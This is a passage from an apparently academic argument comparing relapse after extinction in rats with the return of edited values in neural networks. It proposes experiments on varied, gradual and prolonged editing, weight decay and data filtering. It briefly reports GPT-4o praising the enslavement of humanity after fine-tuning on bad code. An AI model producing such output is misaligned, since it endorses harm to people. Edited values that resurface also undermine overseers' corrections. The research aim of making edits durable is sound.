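Although the argument fails as a whole, parts of it make predictions that experiments could test.

Editing a value in many different situations should make it less likely to return in a new one. Bouton's theory implies this for animals, because more contexts would trigger retrieval of the opposing memory. For networks, Huang and colleagues recommend diverse training data because narrow data produce a stronger rebound. Engineers could edit two copies of a model with the same number of examples, using varied examples for one and uniform examples for the other, until the old value is equally rare in both. They could then test both copies in situations that neither was trained on. If the value returns just as often in the copy with varied training, the prediction is wrong.

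Gradual change can help test whether brains and artificial networks share a mechanism or only an outcome. If a reward loses its worth or becomes unavailable in small steps, an animal should be less likely to treat the change as a new situation, so its old pursuit of the reward should return less. A standard network has no step in training that decides whether to open a new memory, so gradual editing should have little advantage over abrupt editing when both use the same examples in total. If rats relapse as often after a gradual change in reward as after an abrupt one, the results with fear do not extend to values. If gradual editing protects networks from relapse as well as gradual change protects rats, and the weights have moved equally far under gradual and abrupt editing, the two systems are more alike than they now seem.

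Training long after the old value has disappeared from behavior should also make the edit last. In Luo and colleagues' networks, random movement of the weights eventually wore the old representations away. Strong weight decay did so sooner, after about

1 ÷ (η × λ) steps

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. The same process should erode anything else that the new training does not use, including values the engineers want to keep. To test the prediction, they could stop editing one copy early and train another far longer, then compare how fast each relearns the value with a model that never had it. If the longer training changes the old representations but leaves the savings as large as before, then either the representations did not support the value or something else preserved it.

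A related prediction is that, among edits that work equally well at first, those that move the weights further from the originals should last longer, as they did in image classifiers. A penalty that keeps the weights close to the originals, which engineers may add to protect other abilities, should therefore make an edit easier to reverse. The prediction fails if distance is unrelated to relapse across many ordinary edits of the same value. It has no counterpart in animals, because nobody can measure how far a whole brain has moved from its earlier state.

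An agent that never acquired a value has no trace of it to recover. It should learn the value no faster than any other agent learning it for the first time, and a change of context, unrelated training or rounding of the weights should not bring the value out. This is the argument for filtering the training data of language models. But a value can also appear without specific training. GPT-4o praised the enslavement of humanity after learning to write bad code, and rats that had only ever found strong salt disgusting were drawn to its cue the first time they needed salt. In both cases, the agent was already capable of producing the new behavior. The prediction that unlearned values will not emerge in this way would fail if harmless fine-tuning brought out a value as often in models that were never trained on it as in models from which engineers had removed it.
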